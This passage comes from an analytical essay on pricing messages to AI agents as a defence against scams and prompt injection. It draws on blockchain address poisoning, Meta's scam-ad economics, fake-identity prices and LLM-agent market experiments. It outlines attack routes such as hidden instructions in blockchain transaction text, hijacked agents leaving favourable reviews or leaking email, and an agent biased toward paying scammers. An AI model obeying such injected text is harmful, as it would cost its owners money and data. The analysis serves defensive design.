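| Transfers per address attacked | 13 | 16 |
| Stolen per transfer | $4.57 | 1.8 cents |

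The cheaper blockchain had almost 15 times as many attempts and nearly three times as many thefts as Ethereum, but its victims lost about an eighteenth as much money in total, probably because people using Ethereum had more to steal. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fee from any difference in users' wealth, so the before-and-after figures from Fusaka are better evidence.

Attackers sent roughly the same number of transfers to each address on both chains, but they attacked 12 times as many addresses on the cheaper chain as on Ethereum. With a penny fee and one success in 51,600 attempts, each theft on the cheaper chain costs about $516 in fees, so people with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars become worth attacking. On Ethereum, with a dollar fee and one success in 10,000, each theft costs $10,000. Ethereum's fee therefore seems to have protected people with small balances,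 as Herley's theory predicts, and done little for those with large ones.

The same pattern appears in other abuses of cheap blockchains. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) found frauds with newly created tokens more common on BNB Smart Chain, where a fraud cost $10.50 on average to carry out, than on Ethereum, where it cost $400. In *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks*, Lopp counted just under 48,000 suspected poisoning transactions in 18 months, which cost their senders about $25,000 altogether. He argues that such attacks make sense only when fees are low. His totals imply an average fee rate of about 3.4 satoshis per unit of transaction size. At 100 satoshis, a rate he considers far too expensive for this attack, the fees alone would have been roughly $570,000. Bitcoin users also rarely pay the same address twice, which gives attackers fewer mistakes to exploit.

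Low fees attract some flooding that loses money for the sender. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) looked for transactions that change nothing except that the sender pays a fee. These made up 2.6% of transactions on Ethereum, but 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Most of those on the cheaper networks came from speculative trading bots of the kind described earlier. These bots lost money on average after paying for their failed attempts, yet they kept going. The break-even condition assumes that senders stop when they lose money, but when the fee is small, they may not notice or care quickly enough.

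Address poisoning accounted for 53% of the Ethereum transactions that ran successfully but changed nothing. This clutter is a nuisance even for people who lose no money. One Etherscan user received more than 89 email alerts about poisoning after making two payments.

### Scammers who buy advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram pay to show messages to strangers, which makes advertising the largest existing test of paid messages. Reuters obtained internal documents of Meta, which owns both platforms. Its reports from November and December 2025 appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion.

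Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but declined to give it. The category also includes illegal casinos and banned medical products, not just scams.

A narrower estimate in the documents is that Meta showed its users about 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud each day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or 0.13 cents per ad shown. Scammers therefore paid about 160 times as much per view as Storm's pharmacy campaign took in per email, since an ad that someone sees is worth more than an email that a filter probably deletes.

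Scammers also reached Meta's users without paying. According to another internal presentation, users encountered an estimated 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid advertising, such as fake dating profiles and classified ads. In one case, someone took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. A fee charged only to strangers wouldn't have applied to those messages. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with someone he trusted.

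Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters, also tested how much it costs to reach potential victims. He set up ads promising returns of 10% a week and told the agencies selling him access that he wanted to break Meta's rules. They charged him $30 or less per account and a slightly higher commission. With a planned budget of about $300, his ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries, or roughly $8 for each person who responded. If a real scammer could take $1,000 from one in every 100 people who responded, that would cover the cost of the ads.

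### Charging suspected scammers more

Meta tried to use price as a deterrent. Ads on its platforms compete in an auction, and before the bidding, software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when the software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. From 2024, suspicious advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win an auction. Meta's staff called these surcharges "penalty bids".

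Like Gardner-Stephen's proposal for email, this lets the platform act on suspicions too weak to justify a ban. But the threshold for a ban was very high. If the software's estimates were accurate, 90 out of 100 advertisers that it rated 90% likely to be fraudulent were scammers, and they could continue advertising as long as they paid enough.

Stone said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Reuters gives no figures for either change, so outsiders can't tell how well the surcharge worked. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% over 18 months, but that drop reflects all of Meta's efforts against scams, including removing more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

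Part of the effect probably depended on the auction. A scammer who has to bid more loses some ad slots to other advertisers, so users see fewer scam ads even if no scammer gives up. Unless an AI agent reads only the highest bidders' messages, its paid inbox has no such competition, and any scammer who pays the fee gets through.

Beijing Tengze shows the weakness of charging deceptive advertisers instead of refusing them. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from this company, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deception. Meta responded by charging the company more, and says it later ended the relationship. Reuters visited the address the company had given as its headquarters and found a residential street in a mountain town.

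Direct enforcement had a clearer effect. Scams and other banned content brought in 19% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue before a special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. After Meta disbanded the team, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. An internal review in April 2025 concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Google also charges for ads, so the price of advertising is unlikely to explain the difference.

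### When the recipient of the fee profits from scams

A surcharge gives the platform more money for each scam ad it accepts, which partly makes up for the ads it loses. The documents show how this income conflicts with protecting users. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't supposed to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure was a projection, not a hard limit. Small advertisers could be flagged for financial fraud eight times before Meta blocked them, and some large ones could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

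Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the ads that posed the greatest legal risk. According to one document, that revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. An estimate in another document put the cost of checking every advertiser's identity at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of Meta's revenue because some advertisers couldn't or wouldn't pass.

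Taiwan put the cost on the platform instead of the scammer by requiring Meta to verify all advertisers and threatening to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan's digital ministry says that ads for investment scams fell by 96%, though the ministry was also scanning ads with its own software and had opened a website for reporting them. In Meta's tests, verification produced a much smaller immediate drop, of up to 29%, in the places that required it. Meta also found that its systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, so part of the harm moved there.

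Europe may impose a similar cost. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little to protect users from scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, puts the maximum fine at 6% of turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be almost $10 billion, more than Meta earns in a year from the ads with clear signs of fraud.

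A paid inbox creates the same conflict when one party collects the fee and another bears the loss. If the bakery collects a dollar per message and its assistant pays a false invoice, the bakery loses far more than it earned, so it has a strong reason to refuse suspicious mail. But a company that runs inboxes for thousands of businesses and keeps part of each fee is in Meta's position, because it earns money from every attack while its customers bear the losses. Making the company pay for successful scams, or giving the fees to someone who has no say in which messages get through, would remove most of the temptation to let scams through.

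An agent could also have a conflict of interest. If its owner tells it to maximise its income from message charges, it may encourage messages from scammers, because their payments count as much as anyone else's.

### From wallets and ad auctions to AI agents

Address poisoning in its present form should be easy for an agent to resist. Software can compare all 40 characters as easily as four, and it can refuse to pay any address that isn't on an approved list. These precautions cost honest senders nothing, but wallets have been slow to adopt similar ones. Protos mentions research in which only three of 53 wallets gave an explicit warning before a payment to a poisoned address. An agent that relies on shortened addresses, or picks a recipient from its payment history, would have the same weakness.

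Attacks on AI agents will probably have a different success rate too. Address poisoners succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts and still earned several times what they paid. If an attack on AI agents succeeded once in 100 attempts and each success brought in as much as the average theft on Ethereum, the break-even fee would be over $450.

Poisoned payment histories and scam ads don't normally try to take control of the reader, so these measurements aren't direct evidence about prompt injection. However, Pahari and colleagues explain that senders can attach text to a blockchain transaction, and the network stores it without interpreting it. An attacker could use this to put hidden instructions in the records that a payment agent reads. Even if the agent's owner charges $1 for messages to its inbox, the attacker would pay whatever the blockchain charges to write to its payment history.

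Paying for messages can also help attackers find their targets. Address poisoners choose victims by watching public payments. Each payment an agent makes through x402 leaves a public record, so even a tiny one can reveal the address of a wallet that holds much more.

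## The price of fake identities

Address poisoners can create as many new Ethereum addresses as they like, so blocking one doesn't stop them. The same weakness affects any charge or ban that depends on who is sending. An inbox might let strangers send one free message, double the price for repeat messages, or ban anyone who sends a scam. Attackers get around these rules by using a new identity. If each identity costs ten cents, an attacker pays ten cents to send a free first message and another ten cents to return after a ban. Discounts for senders with a good record, like those Liu and Camp proposed for email, are harder to exploit because newcomers pay the full price, but fake identities can vouch for one another.

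### Douceur's result

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack*, published in 2002, the Microsoft researcher John Douceur examined whether a computer on an open network can tell that two identities belong to different parties. He assumed that no central authority vouches for anyone and that the computer has only the information strangers send it. Its only test is then to require each identity to prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a puzzle.

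Douceur proved that such tests have serious limits:

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 10,000 times that participant's resources can therefore pass as 10,000 participants.
- Unless the computer tests all the identities at the same time, an attacker can reuse the same machine for one identity after another, without limit.
- If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, an attacker with enough accepted fakes can add as many more as they like.

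In "The Sybil Attack," John Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one attacker uses many fake identities, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. His result doesn't address how much the fake identities cost. If each identity costs money, an attacker can't spend the same dollar on two of them, but a rich attacker can still buy many.

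### What a fake account costs

Many platforms use phone companies as a rough substitute for a central authority. A new user has to enter a code the platform sends by text message, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

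| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show their phone numbers, so someone who wants to look local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram.

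Not every code works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used real SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise. If buyers also pay for failures, a ten-cent code costs 48 cents per working account at a 21% success rate and 11 cents at 90%.

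Fake accounts were already cheap a decade earlier. MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) describes researchers who bought 121,027 Twitter accounts for just over $5,000, or about four cents each. Google (2015) put the price of Google accounts at about $170 per thousand, or 17 cents each.

Checking phone numbers raised the price of fake accounts. The slides for Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues' *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* list email accounts at $5 per thousand from Mail.ru and $8 per thousand from Yahoo, and phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times as much. But sellers looked for the cheapest numbers that Google would accept. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and reported in *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* that criminals were widely abusing free internet phone services.

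Going after the sellers might raise prices further. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked 27 merchants who appeared to have registered 10% to 20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. The merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from the trade.

AI agents don't necessarily need phone numbers. The agent that wrote to Schneier got a working email address without one. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) measured the cost of registering an agent on Ethereum in its prototype at 2.5 to 12.5 cents, given the network prices it assumes, which is about the same as a phone verification for X.

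### From the price of an account to a cost per message

If an identity costs A and lasts for n messages before a ban, it adds A/n to the cost of each message.

| Identity | Lasts 1 message | Lasts 20 messages | Lasts 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified Mail.ru account, $0.005 | 0.5 cents | 0.025 cents | 0.0005 cents |
| Verification for X, $0.10 | 10 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.01 cents |
| Verification for WhatsApp, $1.02 | $1.02 | 5.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
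| Verification in Japan, $4.93 | $4.93 | 25 cents | 0.5 cents |

Even a low price for identities can stop bulk spam if bans are reasonably quick. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign took in 0.0008 cents per email, so if each account had cost ten cents, the campaign would have lost money unless each account could send about 12,700 emails before being banned.

By contrast, buying a new Japanese identity for every message would reduce the invoice thief's average profit only from $195 to about $190.

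Identity prices also limit how much an attacker pays under the doubling fee described earlier, which starts at one cent. With ten-cent accounts, the attacker's cheapest plan is to send three messages from each account and then replace it. Each message then costs an average of 5.7 cents, so a thousand attempts cost about $57. With $4.93 accounts, the cheapest plan is to send seven messages from each, and a thousand attempts cost about $890. Both sums are small for someone with a 63% chance of stealing $200,000.

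### Raising the price during an attack

If a fixed price for identities is high enough to make 10,000 fakes ruinous, every honest newcomer has to pay it too. The computer scientists Diksha Gupta, Jared Saia and Maxwell Young study how to shift more of the burden to the attacker. Their field is called resource burning, because participants have to prove they have used up a valuable resource, such as computing time.

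*Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2021) describes a system that charges each newcomer one unit, plus one for every identity that joined in a recent period. The system tries to make that period about as long as the usual gap between honest newcomers, so joining in quiet times costs only a unit or two.

An attacker who adds n identities in one period pays 1 + 2 + … + n, which equals n(n + 1)/2. The next honest newcomer pays n + 1. If a unit is worth $1, the costs are:

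| Fake identities added at once | The attacker pays | The next honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $55 | $11 |
| 100 | $5,050 | $101 |
| 1,000 | $500,500 | $1,001 |

The amount an honest newcomer spends grows roughly with the square root of what the attacker spends. Gupta, Saia and Young prove a version of this for a system that people constantly join and leave. If the attacker spends at rate T and honest newcomers arrive at rate J, honest participants together spend at a rate of at most a constant times (√(TJ) + J). They also prove that no method in a large class can improve on this bound, apart from the constant.

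The guarantee requires a decent estimate of how often honest people join, because a sudden crowd of real customers looks like an attack. A patient attacker can add one identity at a time at the price charged when few people are joining, so the system occasionally makes everyone pay again or leave. This keeps the number of fakes down only if the attacker controls a small fraction of everyone's combined resources.

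The method also aims to keep fake identities in the minority. That is enough for a network that makes decisions by voting, but not for an agent's inbox, where one fake sender can deliver a prompt injection however many honest senders there are. That sender pays the lowest price in quiet times. The method doesn't prevent sabotage either. A rich attacker can still drive up the price for newcomers, but has to keep spending to hold it there.

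### Buying a reputation among AI agents

When agents choose whom to buy from, fake identities can make a dishonest seller look popular, which helps an attacker sell poisoned data.

Reviews are especially cheap to fake. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, provides public registries where agents can list themselves and review one another. Zhang, Luo and Kate cite measurements by Xiong and colleagues on three blockchains, where a single top-scoring review could raise the typical rated agent's score above 90. Submitting such a review cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. More than 98% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, appeared to belong to coordinated campaigns.

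Payments should be better evidence, because they cost the buyer money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. To recommend a new seller to an agent, its system finds other buyers who pay the agent's current sellers and checks where else those buyers spend money.

A simple version counts the buyers, so an attacker can exploit it by creating fake ones that each make a tiny payment to one of the agent's usual sellers and another to the attacker's own service. Each payment costs little more than the network fee, which the researchers set at 1.7 cents.

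Their best alternative treats payments as pipes whose capacity depends on the amount paid. It scores a new seller by how much could flow to it from the agent, through the agent's usual sellers and their other customers. A fake buyer can add no more to the attacker's score than it has paid the agent's usual sellers. Payments between the attacker's own accounts don't raise this limit, so the attacker gains nothing by splitting the same money among more identities.

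| Target | Target's spending over 90 days | Cost of top rank when counting buyers | Cost of top rank when following the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest buyer | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 |
| The 79 biggest buyers | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 |
| All 813 buyers tested | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 |

Ranking sellers by tracing payments makes it 23 times as expensive to reach the top rank for every buyer. It loses almost no accuracy, since both methods correctly predicted the next new seller for about 23% of buyers.

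This is progress against cheap manipulation, but $8,259 spread over 813 buyers is only about $10 each. An attacker who expects to steal more than $291 from the biggest buyer could still profit from attacking it. The attacker's net cost may be lower, because the payments buy services that the attacker might be able to use or resell. Ramji and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't control any seller the agent already pays, which is false if the attacker first sells the agent something cheap and harmless.

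Another concern is that some of the history Anduin treats as honest may be manufactured. The researchers removed wallets' payments to themselves, but most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied moved between linked wallets.

### Limiting what fake sellers can take

AgentValve limits how much money can be at risk instead of ranking sellers. Each agent extends trust to others, measured in money. A payment to a stranger goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity lead from the payer to the stranger. The system reserves that capacity until the payer reports on the result or a deadline passes.

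Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one with $10. The dishonest agent can create thousands of fake identities and have them trust one another with millions, but every payment from an honest agent must still pass through one of the two $10 links, so no more than $20 can be at risk at once. In Zhang, Luo and Kate's tests with 10,000 fake identities, the exposure stayed at the limit set by honest agents' links. Under two simpler rules that added up all positive reviews or reported sales, it grew 10,000-fold.

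A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee to get started and receive an equal amount of trust. A fake identity that can take $10 therefore costs $10, which matches the possible loss much better than a flat fee of ten cents.

But after a good review, the seller gets the reserved capacity back, and the buyer trusts the seller with an extra amount equal to the payment. If the buyer doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the system restores the capacity, and the seller can cheat again. The researchers acknowledge that their limit caps the risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. Prompt injection could make this worse, since a hijacked agent might leave the attacker a good review, which would increase the amount the agent can lose next time. The limit also covers only payments made through AgentValve, so it wouldn't stop an injected agent from leaking its owner's email.

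Honest users also face failed payments and fees. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a trust network from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 random payments. Even with the most generous settings they report, only half went through, mostly because the network didn't contain enough trust. Admitting a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment in Anduin's data was one cent. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the fee, and a busier market should contain more trust.

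AgentValve borrows from systems that limited other kinds of abuse, including Ostra, which used chains of trust to reduce unwanted messages. In an inbox designed this way, an attacker couldn't send more junk by creating more identities. But a stranger with no connection to the recipient couldn't write either, and charging for messages is meant to let such strangers write.

### When a stake makes cheating less tempting

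A reputation can also discourage cheating by someone who has spent years earning it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that provides a service and handles its customers' money. A better and longer record brings the agent more business. In each period, it can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of the money and start again with a poor reputation.

More business gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. For each dollar of business, let e be the honest fee and s the amount the agent could steal. Let k be a stake that it forfeits if it cheats, a the cost per period of keeping a dollar locked up, and β the present value of a dollar received next period. If reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

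s − k > (e − ak)/(1 − β)

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is the value of all future honest income from the same business. In the model's standard example, the agent earns 6 cents per dollar honestly and could steal 70 cents.

| Value of a dollar next period | Stake per dollar | Gain from cheating | Value of honesty | Effect of a better reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
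| 90 cents | None | $0.70 | $0.60 | Cheating becomes more tempting |
| 95 cents | None | $0.70 | $1.20 | Cheating becomes less tempting |
| 90 cents | 20 cents, at 3% per period | $0.50 | $0.54 | Cheating becomes less tempting |

An impatient agent with no stake is therefore most dangerous when customers trust it most. The stake in the last row reverses this because it reduces the gain from cheating more than it reduces the value of honest work.

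A larger stake can also make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business if a is greater than 1 − β. A cheat loses the stake once, but an honest agent pays in every period to keep it locked up, and at those values of a the lifetime cost of locking up a dollar is more than a dollar. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations barely change, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the agent's fees exceed the cost of the stake. They leave open what happens with even larger stakes. A larger stake also gives honest agents less reason to invest in good service.

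In the model, the price of registering a new identity seems to matter less than how long it takes to earn a good reputation again. In simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when a cheater had to start over than when it kept its old track record with a lower score. Reputation farming undermines this protection, because starting over is little punishment if a top review costs 0.27 cents.

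*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a registrar that links every agent to a human who bears the sanctions for what it does, so that punishment reaches the person behind the identity. The registrar is a central authority, which Douceur's result assumes is absent. The protection then depends on how hard it is to deceive the registrar or to pay someone else to register.

### Repeat offenders and attackers who need one message

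Charging for accounts works best against senders who have to keep replacing them. A spammer who needs to send a million messages must replace every account that gets banned, while an honest sender can spread the price of one account over years of correspondence. Faster bans widen this gap in cost per message, especially if a ban at one inbox applies at others.

A stake tied to an identity could in theory deter the invoice thief too. If recipients catch 80% of hostile messages and the thief loses the whole stake each time one is caught, the break-even stake is about $244, the same as the single-message deposit calculated earlier. But one stake can cover many messages, so a flour supplier who leaves $244 in place for a year and writes to 500 bakeries gives up about 5 cents in interest per message, compared with $4 for a separate 60-day deposit on each. The supplier loses the same amount under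 either system when a recipient wrongly condemns a message.

The saving disappears if the thief can send many messages before anyone complains. A thousand messages sent at once on one $244 stake cost 24 cents each, and the thief expects to make $195 from each. To prevent this, the system would have to limit how many messages a sender can have awaiting judgment. With a limit of one, the stake offers the same protection as a deposit on every message, but the supplier has to wait for each bakery to reply before writing to the next.

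At ordinary account prices, none of this deters an attacker whose first message is likely to work. If an injection succeeds one time in five and each success is worth $1,000, the average message brings in $200, so paying ten cents for a new identity each time barely reduces the profit. Bans and bad reviews come after the agent has read the message, when the attacker no longer needs the account.

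## Experiments in which senders had to pay

Data from blockchains and ad auctions show how scammers behave at prices set for other reasons. A few researchers have instead run experiments that charged senders, first with people and recently with simulated AI agents.

### Postage in the laboratory

*Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005) reports two laboratory experiments on paid email. According to the Yale Daily News, groups of participants, including some Yale undergraduates, solved an electronic crossword and could email each other questions and answers. They earned money for correct answers and for speed. Some paid a flat rate for email, and others paid a small amount for each message.

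Players who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer people, and they read a larger share of what they received. They also earned less in the game, and Sunder suggested that the price of email might be the reason. That is plausible in a task where people need each other's answers, since an unsent message might have contained a word another player needed for the crossword. The newspaper doesn't report the size of these effects, so they can't help in choosing a price.

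The game had no spammers, so the results show how postage affects people with something useful to say, but not whether it would stop attackers.

The experiments also tested whether recipients treat postage as a sign that a message is important. Kraut and colleagues found that they didn't. In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunder expected postage to signal importance, as a stamp does on a paper letter, and he proposed showing it on the recipient's screen so that people could sort their email by it.

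A later test in a large company had a different result, according to a summary quoted in Ascher's *synthetic economy to tackle email overload* (2008). Employees attached a virtual currency to their emails, and the amount had a statistically significant effect on how quickly recipients opened them, though opening an email sooner doesn't mean believing it. Colleagues who trade a scarce currency at work may learn what a given amount means, which is harder in a short game.

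### Deposits in simulated societies

The closest experiment on AI agents is the inbox study by Sreedhar and colleagues, in which a refundable deposit moves a message up the queue. They simulated societies of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents. In each society, 24 agents share a private interest, and one agent has to find ten of them before its request expires. Each agent can read only a few messages per step, and a language model judges them.

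The researchers deliberately sent so much spam that agents reading in order of arrival never got to a genuine request, so the zero for those agents follows from the design. When agents read messages with deposits first, the requester found about 60% of the right agents at every society size and completed its group in roughly half the societies. These results required a directory of interests or a perfect matching service. A requester that had to search outward could contact at most 1,000 agents, so it did worse in bigger societies.

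The large populations provide less evidence than they seem to, because agents with identical information shared one answer from the model. A run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls, and one bad answer applied to every agent with that information.

Only genuine requests carried deposits in this test, so deposits identified wanted mail perfectly. In a related test on a real email network of 1,005 people, reading messages with deposits first worked as well as unlimited reading time. The requester missed 40% of agents, probably because the model misjudged requests it had read.

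A free filter's results were fairly close to the deposit's. In one of the supporting runs, a simulated sorter that classified 89% of messages correctly reached about half the relevant agents under heavy spam. A language model used as the sorter did much worse on the email network, finding only 21% to 26% as many agents as unlimited reading did, because it often misclassified genuine requests as junk. The case for deposits is weaker where a good filter is available.

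Deposits are also less effective when few people use them. When half the agents on the email network read messages with deposits first, a requester that contacted agents directly found 42% as many agents as it would have if all of them did. When requests had to pass from one contact to the next, it found 5% as many, because a single agent that missed the request cut off everyone further along.

### When unwanted senders also pay

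In another experiment, each agent received 32 messages and could read 4, 8 or 16 of them. The one message it needed carried a deposit, but so did eight others. The table shows how often the agent read the needed message in 100 trials per setting. The last column shows the calculated rate if the agent picked at random among the nine messages with deposits.

| Messages the agent can read | Newest first | Model chooses from one line per message | Deposits first | Random choice among deposits |
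|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 77% | 39% | 44% |
| 8 | 21% | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| 16 | 53% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns nearly match. The deposit usefully narrowed 32 messages to nine, but it was no better than random selection at choosing among those nine. If unwanted senders post s deposits of the same size and the agent reads b messages, an honest sender's chance of being read is about b/(s + 1), up to 100%. An attacker needs 159 deposits to cut that chance to 10% for an agent that reads 16 messages. At $1 each, that is at most $159 per round, which a determined attacker could afford for a while.

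Honest senders would lose money too, because they forfeit the deposit on any message that goes unread. When the agent read four messages, it missed the message it needed in 61% of trials. Refunding deposits on unread messages would be fairer, but attackers would also get back their deposits on unread spam, which would make it much cheaper to crowd out other senders.

Sreedhar and colleagues also varied the size of the attacker's deposit under heavy spam. They describe the outcomes without percentages:

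| Attacker's deposit | Result |
|---|---|
| Half the required amount | The attacker gains no priority |
| The required amount | The agent is back to reading in order of arrival |
| Twice the required amount | Genuine requests go unread |

An attacker who matches the deposit can presumably shut out most honest senders, since agents that read messages in order of arrival found no honest senders among that much spam. The researchers conclude that an attacker who matches or exceeds the deposit can defeat a fixed priority rule.

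These runs show what happens once an attacker has posted a deposit, but not how large a deposit would make an attacker give up, because the simulation decided which messages carried deposits. The researchers leave the study of senders' incentives to later work.

Deposits have one security advantage that the study doesn't explore. Software can sort messages by deposit without showing the model any of their text. When the model instead chooses what to read from one line per message, every sender can put a line of text in front of it without paying, and an attacker could use that line to give it an instruction. The advantage disappears as soon as the agent opens a message whose sender has paid.

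### Does payment make a message more believable?

Neither study measured whether paid messages hijack the reader, or whether an agent trusts a message more because its sender paid. The second question matters because even a tiny increase in trust could cancel the effect of a fee. If paying a fee f raises the attacker's chance of success by Δ, the attacker gains Δ times V, the payoff. The fee makes the attack more profitable, not less, whenever

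Δ > f/V

If the fee is $1 and a successful attempt earns $1,000, a 0.1 percentage point increase in the success rate offsets the fee. For a thief trying to redirect a $200,000 invoice payment, one extra success in 200,000 attempts is enough.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether a fee or deposit makes a language model trust a message. In the nearest randomised experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models a mock online shop and randomly attached labels to its eight products. The table shows how the labels changed a product's chance of being chosen, if that chance would otherwise be 10%.

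| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three models trusted a product slightly less when the label showed that the seller had paid, and much more when the shop seemed to recommend it. The pattern also appeared when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page. These models are more than a year old, and choosing a stapler is different from deciding whether to believe a supplier. Still, the result suggests that the wording of a label matters. An agent might be more careful with a message marked "advertisement, $1 paid", and less careful if the same payment earned the sender a "verified sender" badge.

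The amount a sender pays may affect a model less than how the message is labeled. In an example from *LLM-Auction* (2025), a model had to work advertisements into its answer and could see how much each advertiser had bid. It hardly reacted to bids of 41 and 1, or when the bid of 1 was raised to 100. After it was trained to take bids into account, it gave higher bidders more prominence. An agent that ignores how much senders pay may therefore stop doing so if its training rewards it for earning message fees.

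Models also seem bad at inferring the other side's motives from prices. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services, in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Sellers have a reason to recommend whichever service earns them more, but the customers, played by GPT-5.1, didn't infer sellers' intentions from profit margins. An agent like that might not conclude that a sender who risks a deposit must be honest, and this failure would protect it from scammers who pay to look honest.

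### Money staked on a claim

A message might be somewhat more trustworthy if the sender loses a deposit for lying. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a bad one for $2 and sell either as good for $8, so lying earned $6 instead of $4. In one version of the market, sellers could stake $8 on a claim that a product was good. A buyer who had received a bad product could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss.

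When buyers' ratings were the only check on sellers, an average of 45.8 of 357 sales were counterfeit, meaning bad products sold as good. With optional stakes, the average fell to 14 of about 462. The stakes made less difference when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war, with 8 counterfeit sales in the market with stakes and 9.8 in the market without them.

Lei and colleagues suggest that sales rose because buyers saw the stakes as a sign of credibility. But their appendix shows that buyers had more money than they needed and bought everything on sale in every version of the experiment. Sales therefore rose because sellers offered more products. The experiment shows that stakes changed what sellers did, but it can't show whether stakes affected buyers' trust.

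The evidence about people is better. In *Truth warrants*, Nichols (2025) paid 1,490 social media users to share headlines. Everyone gained five cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost five cents for a boring one, whether or not it was true. One group could also vouch for a headline, gaining ten cents if it was true and losing ten cents if it was false. A second group could vouch for free, and a third couldn't vouch at all.

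| Option | True headlines shared for each false one |
|---|---|
| No vouching | 0.78 |
| Free vouching | 1.00 |
| Vouching with money at stake | 1.64 |

Compared with no vouching, the stake increased the sharing of true headlines by 24 percentage points and reduced the sharing of false ones by 8 points. Free vouching increased the sharing of true headlines by 10 points but had no clear effect on the sharing of false ones. Across three experiments, Nichols found that the system also made readers consider the news more accurate.

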